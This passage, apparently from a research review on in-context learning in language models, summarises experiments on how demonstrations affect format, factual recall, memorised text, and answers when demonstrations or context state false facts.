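This distinction comes from research on classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models 16 demonstrations each and then replaced the labels with random ones. Scores fell by 0–5 points for nearly all the models, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Other changes lowered scores more. Using random English words as labels lowered them by a further 5–16 points when the models predicted labels directly, and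 replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3–16 points in most set-ups. The demonstrations helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the layout.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the demonstrations and applying what pretraining taught the model about it. A model that uses only this ability ignores which answer belongs to which input:

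P(answer | new input, demonstration pairs) = P(answer | new input, demonstration inputs, demonstration answers)

Task learning means learning a new mapping from the demonstration pairs. To measure it, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1, and reassigned them for each prompt so that the model could not rely on associations from pretraining. They measured task recognition with random labels.

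With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance after eight demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but large ones improved steadily. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the true labels.

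Task recognition and task learning seem to use different parts of the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the attention heads most involved in task recognition attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, much as the heads behind function vectors attend to the answers. The heads for task learning attend more to the new question. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is correlated with worse use of demonstrations.

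Factual recall fits neither category exactly. The answer comes from pretraining, as in task recognition, but the pairing of inputs with answers matters, as in task learning. If the demonstrations paired Einstein with England and Newton with Germany, they would no longer show nationality. Wu, Khan and colleagues suggest that demonstrations serve task recognition when the prompt already states the relation in words, and task learning when the model has to infer it from the pairs alone. This is a useful rough guide, although a relation such as birth year is hardly new to the model. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent task learning may be an advanced form of recognition.

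### Separating format from recall in FACT-BENCH

FACT-BENCH, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues built, shows how much of a gain comes from format. Its 20,000 questions about facts from Wikidata cover 20 domains and 134 properties, such as birthplace and the number of floors in a building. Each answer also appears in the subject's Wikipedia article, so a model has probably met it in training. The questions are split evenly between subjects whose articles have many readers and subjects whose articles have few.

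Yuan and colleagues tested 31 models with 0, 1, 6 and 10 demonstrations. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, included an instruction to answer concisely without explanation. The ten demonstrations each covered a different relation, such as a soldier's branch of service, the founder of a band or the architectural style of a house. They therefore could not indicate which relation the next question was about, but the question itself stated it.

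These are the percentages of correct answers on the 2,000 hand-checked questions, first with no demonstrations and then with ten:

| Model | Exact match | Contains |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 3.45 → 30.45 | 30.35 → 31.55 |
| LLaMA-7B | 14.65 → 35.05 | 35.20 → 36.75 |
| LLaMA-65B | 35.25 → 52.45 | 49.20 → 54.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.45 → 40.75 | 29.25 → 42.60 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 49.75 → 53.55 | 52.60 → 56.40 |
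| GPT-4 | 58.60 → 65.90 | 64.65 → 69.15 |

The difference between the two scores is roughly the share of answers that include the right words but have the wrong form. The gain in exact match therefore has two parts:

gain in exact match = gain in Contains + reduction in the difference between the scores

For LLaMA-7B, the difference between the Contains and exact-match scores shrinks by 18.85 points, from 20.55 to 1.70, while Contains rises by 1.55. Together these changes make up the 20.40-point gain in exact match, so format accounts for over nine tenths of the improvement. For GPT-4, the difference shrinks by only 2.80 points while Contains rises by 4.50, so format does not explain most of its 7.30-point gain.

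The Contains metric can give too much credit to long, rambling answers, which may inflate base models' zero-shot scores. Comparing one demonstration with ten avoids most of this problem, since one is usually enough to make the answers short. From one demonstration to ten, LLaMA-7B gained 1.80 points by exact match and 2.60 by Contains. GPT-4 gained about 6 points on both, and LLaMA-65B more than 5.

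It is less clear how the later demonstrations help the larger models. They may show how specific an answer should be, since a correct answer fails Contains if it is less complete than the reference. They may also make a model more likely to give its best guess, or help it retrieve the fact. GPT-4's improvement was smaller on the full set of 15,000 test questions, where its Contains score rose from 58.47% to 61.39%.

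Mistral-7B, also a base model with about 7 billion parameters, does not follow LLaMA-7B's pattern. It gained slightly more by Contains than by exact match, so its zero-shot answers were evidently not right answers buried in long text. It either failed to recall the facts or often produced something other than an answer, and the scores do not show which.

### Format effects in newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 also show that demonstrations can correct the format without improving the underlying ability. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) used demonstrations with worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Their prompts asked for the final answer in a box, but common scoring programs took the last number in the output, which made demonstrations appear to help. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the number in the box, the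 zero-shot prompt did better than all the few-shot ones.

They also replaced the questions and solutions in the demonstrations with "xxx", leaving only the phrase that introduced the final answer. Under the original scoring, these nearly empty demonstrations still helped somewhat. When they removed the phrase too, accuracy returned to about the zero-shot level. Weaker or older models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, solved more problems with complete demonstrations even under the corrected scoring, so their gain did not come only from learning the format.

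The pattern is similar in models that process speech. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), one demonstration raised Phi-4-Multimodal's share of correctly formatted outputs from 60.12% to 98.58% on one group of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash already reached 98.68% without a demonstration. Correct formatting did not lead to high performance on the tasks.

These experiments show that a few-shot gain can't be interpreted unless the scoring method is sound. They did not test the recall of stored facts, where a demonstration might help in other ways. One way to improve scoring is to have a second model judge the answers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to judge answers to closed-book questions. It agreed with human judges on 92% of 200 sampled answers and accepted none that the humans rejected. By this measure, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered 30.15%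 of the Natural Questions test correctly zero-shot. Few of its failures can therefore be due to phrasing alone.

### Asking a question without stating it

The wording of a request can also obscure the relation. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) tested a model with 13 billion parameters on birthplaces, using twenty sentence templates. Accuracy was 21.5% with "was born and raised in", 19.6% with "was born in" and 2.3% with "starting point was".

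Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by removing the template altogether. Their zero-prompt estimator presents subjects *x* and answers *y* for a single relation, separated by spaces, and ends with the subject in question:

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x

For birth years, a short version of the prompt is "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The prompt doesn't mention birth, so the model has to infer the relation from the pairs. The main experiments used 50 pairs, so this is many-shot prompting despite the name "zero-prompt".

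The physicist Peter Grünberg, born in 1939, shows what the pairs add. Llama 2 7B produced these continuations:

| Prompt | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Peter Grünberg was born in | Munich in 1939 and obtained |
| Two full sentences about other laureates' birth years, then "Peter Grünberg was born in" | 1939 and has a birthday |
| Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg | 2007 Mohammed Hanif |
| Four bare pairs, then "Peter Grünberg" | 1939, Albert Szent- |

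In the first prompt, "born in" could be followed by a place or a year, and two demonstrations show which is wanted. After one bare pair, the model answers with a year, but not the birth year. It may have recalled the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize, 2007, instead. With four pairs, it gives the correct year.

To compare the methods on a larger scale, Wu and colleagues used 12 relations and four open models. The average accuracies in open generation and on their 100-option multiple-choice test were:

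| Prompt | Open generation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Templates collected by a program | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Hand-written templates | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 50 bare pairs | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The pairs improve on hand-written templates by 0.16 in open generation but by only 0.07 in multiple choice. They help with both the format and the relation in open generation, but multiple-choice options already fix the format, so there the pairs can help only with the relation.

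The 0.07 gain is only an approximate measure of how much the relation matters. The wrong options are answers to the same question about other subjects, so they partly reveal the relation too. A list of birth years, for example, rules out Munich and probably 2007. The hand-written templates also already score 0.71, which leaves less room for improvement. The gain was much larger for some relations, such as the position an athlete plays, where multiple-choice accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43.

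The estimator removes the templates' wording and adds 50 demonstrations. Wu and colleagues partly separated these two changes by putting template wording back between each subject and its answer, with the same number of demonstrations. For the one relation they tested, a programme's original broadcaster, bare pairs did as well as the worded demonstrations, and better in some models. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from the demonstrations, with wording adding little once there are 50.

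Because the same prompt works for any model, Wu and colleagues could compare 49 models on 20,000 facts from 50 relations. Larger models generally scored higher. Llama 2 scored 0.741 with 7 billion parameters and 0.846 with 70 billion, while Pythia rose from 0.334 with 70 million to 0.648 with 12 billion. But the larger models also missed some facts that the smaller ones got right. The largest Llama 2 model chose correctly on about 80% of the facts that the smallest got right, and the largest Pythia model on only about 40%. Some of the small models' correct choices may have been guesses, even with 100 options, because some answers are more common than others.

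If a model continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", it has matched Germany with the right city, but it has not been tested on the word "capital". A template that includes the word tests both. Wu and colleagues leave open which is the better test of knowledge. Bare pairs have an advantage for estimating what a model stores, because the result depends less on how the model interprets a particular phrase. To predict whether the model will answer an ordinary question, a tester also needs to measure how it handles the phrasing.

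### How many demonstrations are enough

When the question already states the relation, a few demonstrations provide most of the benefit. Yuan and colleagues tested the LLaMA models with every number of demonstrations from 0 to 10, and exact-match scores levelled off after three to five. Scores for most of their 31 models changed little between 6 and 10 demonstrations, but GPT-4 gained another 2.55 points on exact match and 2.70 on Contains. In Min and colleagues' classification and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy rose little beyond eight demonstrations.

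Models can need more demonstrations when these are bare pairs, since the pairs also have to convey the relation. Wu and colleagues gave models up to 50 pairs of Nobel laureates and birth years and tested them on 900 other laureates. They recorded how many pairs each model needed to reach 95% of the accuracy it had with all 50. Models that knew more of the birth years needed fewer pairs.

One likely reason is that a model can identify the relation in a pair only if it has stored the fact. A model that has stored Einstein's birth year can identify "Einstein 1879" as a birth year, but without that fact the year could equally be that of a prize or a death. A weaker model has stored fewer of the facts, so it needs a longer list to include enough of them. Wu and colleagues also suspect that stored knowledge explains the difference, although they did not test this directly. In their experiments,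 pairs whose facts the model had not stored did little harm, whereas false pairs did a lot.

They also measured the probability that Mistral-7B assigned to each birth year in a single list of 200 correct pairs, given the preceding pairs. The probability rose early in the list and then levelled off at an average of about 0.85. Some later years still had low probabilities, possibly because the model stores those facts only weakly or not at all.

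More demonstrations do not always help, even in recent models. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with 0 to 8 demonstrations. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
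| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

A bug in the program that read the answers initially made Llama 3.3 70B look much worse. The table uses scores from the corrected program, so the bug does not explain the remaining decline. But Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of demonstrations for each number of demonstrations tested, so a few unhelpful ones could account for some of the drops. The results show that no number of demonstrations is best for every model, but they do not establish which number to use.

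Model size does not predict the benefit either. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), 12 of 20 instruction-tuned models gave more acceptable answers on a test of simple instructions with three demonstrations than with none. Within the Qwen family, the models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters improved, but those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion did not.

### Demonstrations that bring out memorised text

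Models store some passages of their training data word for word, and demonstrations can help them recall these passages too. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the beginning of an item from a public dataset and had it write the rest. The demonstrations were other items from the same dataset, each split into a beginning and an end. They tested 200 items from each of four datasets that GPT-4 had probably seen in training. They counted an item as memorised if GPT-4's continuation matched the original exactly or nearly.

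Depending on the dataset, GPT-4 reproduced 11–16.5% of the items without demonstrations, 18–63.5% with 25 or 50, and 24–75% with 100 or 200. The share levelled off after 25 demonstrations at about 40% for TREC, a set of questions, and about 53% for DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. For WNLI, a set of sentence pairs about the meaning of pronouns, it kept rising and reached 75% with 200 demonstrations. Some near matches also became exact as Golchin and colleagues added demonstrations.

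The example texts accounted for most of the effect. Removing the category labels made little difference except in WNLI, where the same first sentence can be paired with several second sentences and the label helps determine which is correct. An instruction that named the dataset improved the zero-shot results but added almost nothing when the prompt contained 25 demonstrations. The demonstrations evidently showed the model what kind of continuation to produce at least as well as the instruction did.

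Some of the increase may not come from memorisation, however. One WNLI item pairs "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful" with "Pete is very successful". After enough similar examples, a model could work out that the second sentence replaces the pronoun with a name, and write that sentence without having seen it. Running the same test on comparable text that GPT-4 had never seen would show how often this happens, but Golchin and colleagues did not do this.

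They also found that GPT-4 classified items better with demonstrations in the three datasets where it reproduced about 40% or more of the text. In those datasets, accuracy and the share of reproduced text rose together, with correlations of 0.88 to 1.00. But each correlation is based on only five data points, one for each number of demonstrations tested, and both measures could have risen because the demonstrations made the request clearer. GPT-4 was the only model in the main experiments. In a pilot study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not follow the required format reliably, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety filters prevented it from reproducing the text.

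## Demonstrations the model knows, does not know, or is told falsely

Most experiments so far used true demonstrations and did not check whether the model could have answered their questions itself. A true demonstration is known if the model can answer its question and unknown if it cannot. Five questions about obscure people could lead a model to produce plausible names instead of facts it has stored, while five easy questions could lead it to give only its safest answers. False demonstrations, which state a wrong answer, might harm recall more than either kind of true demonstration.

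### Comparing known and unknown demonstrations

*Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge* (Lee, Atreya and colleagues, 2023) compared known and unknown demonstrations on closed-book questions with several correct answers. The questions came from AmbigQA, where ambiguous questions have two or three answers on average, and from QAMPARI and QUEST, where the average is more than ten. The main models were Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5.

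They first used each candidate demonstration as a test question, with the five most similar questions as its demonstrations. A candidate counted as known if the model gave exactly the right set of answers, as half-known if it scored about 0.5, and as unknown if none of its answers was right. The score was F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct (P) with the share of the correct answers that the model gives (R):

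F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has four correct answers and the model gives two of them and nothing else, P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

Demonstrations that resemble the test question usually help more, so a known set might score higher only because its questions were more similar to the test questions. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues computed each candidate's average similarity to all the others. They kept the 999 candidates whose averages were closest to the median (499 for QUEST) and drew each set of five from this group. They used the same five demonstrations for every test question, and for most conditions they averaged the results of four such sets. The baseline was a random set, made up mostly of questions the model could not answer (average F1 of 0.18).

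These are the scores on the test questions, as percentages:

| Dataset and model | Unknown | Random | Half-known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 2 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| QAMPARI, Llama 2 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-3.5 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| QUEST, Llama 2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| QUEST, GPT-3.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

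In the body of their paper, Lee and colleagues report no clear winner between known and unknown demonstrations, although their abstract states that unknown ones lower performance. Their table supports the finding of no clear winner, with known demonstrations doing better in four of the six rows and unknown ones in the other two. The largest gap, 1.1 points, occurred once in each direction, both times with Llama 2.

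The half-known sets scored highest in every row, but only by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Under a more lenient score that gives credit for partly matching answers, they came first in four of the six rows. Lee and colleagues suggest that such sets lead the model both to use what it has stored and to make educated guesses. The known demonstrations may also have shown shorter lists of answers, because a model can more easily answer a question completely if the question has few answers. Controlling for similarity would not remove that difference in length.

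Llama 2's results were also mixed on tasks that test reasoning rather than recall. It solved 33.1% of a set of school mathematics problems when given six demonstrations it had previously got wrong, compared with 32.0% when given six it had got right. On two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the demonstrations it had got wrong lowered its accuracy by about six or seven points. It scored highest on all three tasks when given three demonstrations of each kind.

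### Changing only the answer shown

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues changed only which correct answer each demonstration gave to its question. For a question asking who was president of the United States, for example, the demonstration can give a famous president or a little-known one.

They measured how familiar an answer was to the model by its perplexity, which is computed from the probabilities of the answer's *n* tokens:

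perplexity = (P(t₁) × P(t₂) × … × P(tₙ))^(−1/n)

A lower perplexity means a more familiar answer. An answer whose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, while one whose tokens have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 has a perplexity of 5.

On all three datasets, scores tended to rise as the answers in the demonstrations became more familiar. This is better evidence that familiarity matters, because the questions cannot account for the difference. However, the effect may reflect which stored answer the model chooses more than whether it can retrieve one. Each demonstration showed a single answer, so the model also gave just one, and any correct answer earned credit. After demonstrations with famous presidents, a model may tend to give the best-known answer, which is also the one it is most likely to get right.

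### Unknown demonstrations that did little harm

Wu, Khan and colleagues replaced 40 of the 200 pairs in a bare list of Nobel laureates and birth years with invented people and invented years. Mistral-7B gave the invented years probabilities close to zero. The probabilities of the real birth years barely changed, whether the invented pairs were in one block or at random positions. This only approximates a test of unknown facts, because an invented person has no true birth year, but the model had no more information about these people than about a real person missing from its training data.

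Unknown people in a short list can prevent the model from recalling a correct fact. Llama 2 7B gave the correct birth year for Peter Grünberg, 1939, after four true pairs, but answered 2022 after four pairs with unknown people. When the demonstrations were full sentences with "was born in", two unknown people did not prevent the correct answer. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that a bare list must contain some known facts for the model to infer the relation. The 160 real laureates left in the long list were enough for that.

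Yuan and colleagues tested models on FACT-BENCH, where each question states its relation. They gave each model up to 32 demonstrations, drawn either from questions it had answered correctly or from questions it had answered wrongly. When the demonstrations gave the true answers, both kinds led to comparable scores.

These results may not disagree much. Most of the differences Lee and colleagues found are about one point or less. Yuan and colleagues could have missed a difference of that size, because a score near 50% on 2,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

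If the effect is real, the type of question is one possible cause. A FACT-BENCH question has one answer, so the model needs to learn little from the demonstrations beyond how to write it. Lee and colleagues' questions have several answers, so the demonstrations also indicate how many to list and how obscure they may be. The proportion of unknown demonstrations differed too, from five out of five in Lee and colleagues' unknown sets to one in five in the list of laureates.

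Both comparisons also treat a fact as unknown if the model answered one question about it wrongly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a proxy. Some of these wrong answers were probably recall failures, so the unknown sets may include facts the model had stored. That would make known and unknown demonstrations look more alike than they are.

### False answers to known and unknown questions

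False demonstrations have much larger effects. Yuan and colleagues replaced each answer in the ten demonstrations of their standard prompt with the answer to another question about the same property. For example, the answer for Henry Curtis's military branch changed from the Royal Navy to the United States Marine Corps, and the answer for the number of floors in Premier Tower changed from 78 to 164. The answers kept the same format, so a change in format cannot explain a drop in the score.

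Exact-match scores fell from 52.45% to 29.45% for LLaMA-65B, from 53.45% to 37.05% for Falcon-180B, and from 48.9% to 43.2% for LLaMA-33B. Smaller models' scores hardly changed. The instruction-tuned versions of the LLaMA, Falcon and MPT models lost less than the base models.

The large models had probably stored more of the ten facts, so Yuan and colleagues next separated model size from knowledge of the demonstrations. For each of five models, they attached false answers either to questions that the model had answered correctly or to questions that it had answered wrongly. These are exact-match scores on the test questions:

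| Model | Number of false demonstrations | About known facts | About unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 10 | 26.60% | 42.90% |
| LLaMA-33B | 10 | 42.20% | 46.25% |
| LLaMA-13B | 32 | 24.45% | 40.80% |
| text-davinci-002 | 10 | 41.60% | 41.30% |
| text-davinci-002 | 20 | 34.10% | 42.80% |
| text-davinci-002 | 32 | 29.95% | 40.55% |

The fifth model, LLaMA-7B, scored about the same in all conditions. Compared with ten true demonstrations, LLaMA-65B lost 25.85 points when the false answers contradicted facts it knew, but only 9.55 points when they concerned facts it did not know. For text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, the two kinds of false answers had the same effect with ten demonstrations but clearly different effects with 20. LLaMA-13B was also unaffected until the prompt contained more false answers. With 32 false answers about known facts, it lost about 17 points.

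False answers to unknown questions harm the largest LLaMA model, which loses 9.55 points. It may have stored the true answers to some of these questions but failed to recall them. It could also detect that some answers are false without having stored the true ones. For example, one of the standard false demonstrations gives "Tennessee Volunteers football" as an Australian rules football club, which is implausible even to someone who has never heard of the player in the question.

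These results seem to conflict with those of Min and colleagues, who found that random labels lowered models' scores by only a few points on classification tasks, but both may be correct for the models and tasks tested. A random label is sometimes correct by chance, whereas every substituted answer in FACT-BENCH is meant to be wrong. Even then, only models above a certain size scored much lower with the substituted answers.

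Altered birth years also did more harm than invented people in the list of laureates. Wu, Khan and colleagues changed the years of 40 real laureates among the 200, and the probabilities of the correct years nearby fell substantially, again with both arrangements. In a bare list, a false year such as "Einstein 1872" also makes it less clear that the relation is birth year. After four pairs, three of them false, Llama 2 7B gave Grünberg's birth year as 2007, the year of his Nobel Prize, but after two full sentences with false birth years it still gave the correct year, 1939. The questions in FACT-BENCH state the relation, so confusion about it cannot be the main reason for the losses there.

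### How false demonstrations act across the layers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, examined what happens inside models that receive false demonstrations. They used 14 text-classification datasets and 11 models, and mostly changed the labels consistently within each prompt. For example, every positive review in a prompt might be labelled "negative".

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with such labels than with true ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower when half the labels were true. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the specific wrong label the demonstrations implied, so it was following their pattern, not just making more random errors.

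Halawi and colleagues then converted the hidden states at each layer into token probabilities to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar after true and false demonstrations. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets, and accuracy after false demonstrations then declined. Stopping after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole network on all but one dataset. For Llama 2 7B, stopping after layer 19 was better on all 14 datasets.

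Most of the decline in GPT-J came from attention in the later layers. With false labels, its average accuracy was 37.4%. Switching off all attention heads after layer 16 raised this to 47.6%, while switching off the MLPs in the same layers raised it only to 38.0%. Neither change made much difference when the demonstrations were true.

A few attention heads caused a large share of the effect. In a toy task whose demonstrations labelled tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", one head attended to that label when the model had to classify "beet", which made the same wrong answer more likely. Halawi and colleagues switched off the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly. This reduced the gap in accuracy between true and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets, although they had chosen the heads using only the toy task. Switching off five random heads had little effect.

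The result varies between models, however. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model with 20 billion parameters, switching off late attention slightly lowered accuracy after false demonstrations, from 45.2% to 44.4%. Some models did better when stopped early even after true demonstrations, so a decline in the late layers is not specific to false demonstrations.

The attention heads that Halawi and colleagues identified copy a wrong label from the prompt. The ten standard demonstrations in FACT-BENCH each concern a different relation, so the prompt usually contains no wrong answer that would fit the new question. Copying therefore cannot fully explain LLaMA-65B's errors. But as in Halawi and colleagues' experiments, the model may first move towards the right answer before later layers move it away.

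### Lost access or an inference about the text

The drop in FACT-BENCH has two possible explanations, and both would be recall failures. The false answers may disrupt retrieval, so that the model loses access to the fact. Or the model may still be able to retrieve the fact but infer from the demonstrations that a false answer should come next. Yuan and colleagues favour the second explanation, and write that contradicting known facts teaches models "to lie".

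Falsehoods about unknown facts did much less damage than falsehoods about known ones, which supports the second interpretation. A model can usually recognise an answer as false only if it has stored the true one. If false text simply disrupted retrieval, both kinds should do about the same damage.

False answers in the demonstrations did not affect LLaMA-7B, even though it had answered the same questions correctly. To be affected, a model must also follow the pattern across the demonstrations, and Pan and colleagues found that small models are worse at learning new patterns from a prompt.

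*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why training to predict text could lead a model to make such an inference. If false statements tend to occur together in the training text, a false statement makes it more likely that the next one will be false too. A model that keeps track of whether earlier statements were false therefore predicts the text better.

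They illustrated the benefit with a simple data source that produces two subject-answer pairs at a time. With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise, the source picks both at random from a large set *A*. A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than this on the second:

P(second answer is correct) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

Suppose ρ is 0.99 and there are 512 possible answers. The formula gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.99. But if the first answer is wrong, the source must be picking at random, and the second answer has only a 1/512 chance of being correct, or about 0.002. The best prediction then gives almost no weight to a fact that the model has stored perfectly.

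When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on such data, the models memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. For a long time afterwards, they gave the correct second answer even when the first answer was false. After about 7,500 batches, their hidden states began to distinguish true from false pairs, and the probability of the correct answer after a false pair fell at about the same time. The models still remembered the facts, since they continued to give the correct answer after a true pair.

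The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. That label marks events that, according to the article, did not happen. An article can correctly report that two events did not happen, so the label does not measure whether the article's statements are true.

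They also tested Llama 3 8B on facts about the languages people speak. Putting two false sentences first, instead of two true ones, reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55. They then computed the difference between the model's average hidden states for true and for false statements, and added a multiple of it to the hidden states at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the model could still retrieve the fact, at least in part.

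This test covered one relation in one model, and nobody has applied it to the FACT-BENCH prompts used in these experiments. Saying that the model infers false answers are wanted may also be too specific. After a false pair, the simplest of Ravfogel and colleagues' models spread its probability over many wrong answers instead of settling on one. A large model might likewise treat the text as unreliable and become less certain of everything. Examining the wrong answers and their probabilities could help distinguish these two explanations. Overall, the evidence favours the view that the model infers something about the text, but it does not rule out some interference with retrieval.

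### A false statement about the fact in question

False demonstrations misstate facts other than the one being queried. A prompt can also contradict the queried fact itself, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on prompts of this kind. The models were from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families and had between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. Some were base models and others had further training.

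The main test paired 218 countries with the capitals of other countries, which gave 47,299 prompts. Smaller sets covered athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and official languages. For each prompt, Fouilhé and colleagues recorded whether the model gave the stored answer, such as Warsaw, or the false answer from the prompt, such as London.

The models usually gave the false answer. Averaged over all models and relations, they gave the stored answer 24% of the time. The share was 30% for capitals, 58% for official languages and 7% for company founders.

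A low share can mean that a model could not recall the fact even without the contradicting statement. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors without it, so the prompt had no recalled fact to override. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals and of the languages without the contradiction, so for these facts the prompt's answer did compete with a memorised one.

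Larger models gave the stored answer more often, partly because they store more. Across all relations, the rank correlation between size and the share of stored answers was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model had a higher share. The trend also depended on the model family. The share of false answers fell from 89% in the Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters to 40% in the one with 14 billion, but in the Pythia family it was 71% in the smallest model and 81% in the largest.

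This result is compatible with FACT-BENCH, in which false demonstrations affected large models most, because the two experiments test different things. A false statement about Poland's capital gives the model an answer to copy, and the model is less likely to copy it if the true fact is strongly stored. The false demonstrations in FACT-BENCH do not contain an answer to the new question. They affect a model only if it detects that they are false and applies the pattern to another fact, which a model that has stored more facts is better able to do.

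The effect of further training differed between model families. Compared with the matching base models, the further-trained Qwen3 models gave the stored answer 12.7 points less often on average. The instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave it 20.9 points more often, and the Ministral-3 models trained for reasoning gave it 5.0 points less often. For book authors, the rate fell 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rose 61.6 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 model of the same size.

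These prompts were plain text, without the markers that chatbots use to separate a user's message from the reply, and the models could generate only ten tokens. The models may therefore behave differently in ordinary use, especially those trained to reason before answering.

### How the question's wording changes the outcome

Fouilhé and colleagues followed the same false statement with five different requests for the capital. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B almost never favoured the stored answer when the request was "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" (0.0% over 2,000 prompts). It favoured the stored answer 71.0% of the time with "The capital of Poland is" and 95.0% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-32B favoured it 2.1% of the time with the question and 95.2% with the "Of course" wording.

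The older GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points across the five wordings. In the Pythia family, the range grew from 22.6 points in the smallest model to 89.8 in the largest.

Jang and colleagues found that the words just before an answer can determine whether a model recalls a fact. In Fouilhé and colleagues' study, the wording determines which of two available answers the model gives. "Of course" may suggest common knowledge, while another of the five wordings, "I learned that the capital of Poland is", may refer back to the statement just before it. When some unrelated text separated that statement from "I learned that", most Pythia models almost always favoured the false answer. Fouilhé and colleagues do not claim to know which features of the wording are responsible.

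The 0.0% result comes from only one wording, so it does not show that Qwen3-14B has lost the capitals it memorised or that it always follows the prompt.

### Repetition, true statements and unrelated prose

Repeating the false statement once led all the Pythia models to favour it in 85–97% of prompts. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim increased the share of false answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

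Negation affected large and small models differently. When the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London, the largest Pythia model favoured London in 51% of cases and the smallest in 96%. When the prompt stated that the capital "is not London", the figures were 9% and 97%. Small models thus seem to repeat the city named in the prompt even when the statement is negated.

Fouilhé and colleagues also placed true statements about other countries' capitals between the false statement and the question. These resemble true demonstrations written as sentences. With 128 tokens of them, the share of false answers fell in six of the seven Pythia models, for example from 51% to 31% in the largest. The true statements may have suggested that a true answer should follow, as Ravfogel and colleagues' account would predict. They may also have drawn attention away from the false statement by mentioning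 many other capitals. This second explanation would fit a result from Pythia-1.4B with 512 tokens of true statements, where the share of false answers was 29.6% when all the true statements came after the false one, but 7.8% when half came before it and half after.

Text about an unrelated subject can have an even larger effect. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%. The passage contained no countries or capitals, so it gave no support to the false answer. When the same passage came before the false statement, the share was only 41%, so length alone cannot explain the increase. A tendency to copy the most recent information cannot explain it either, because the false statement had less influence when it was closer to the question.

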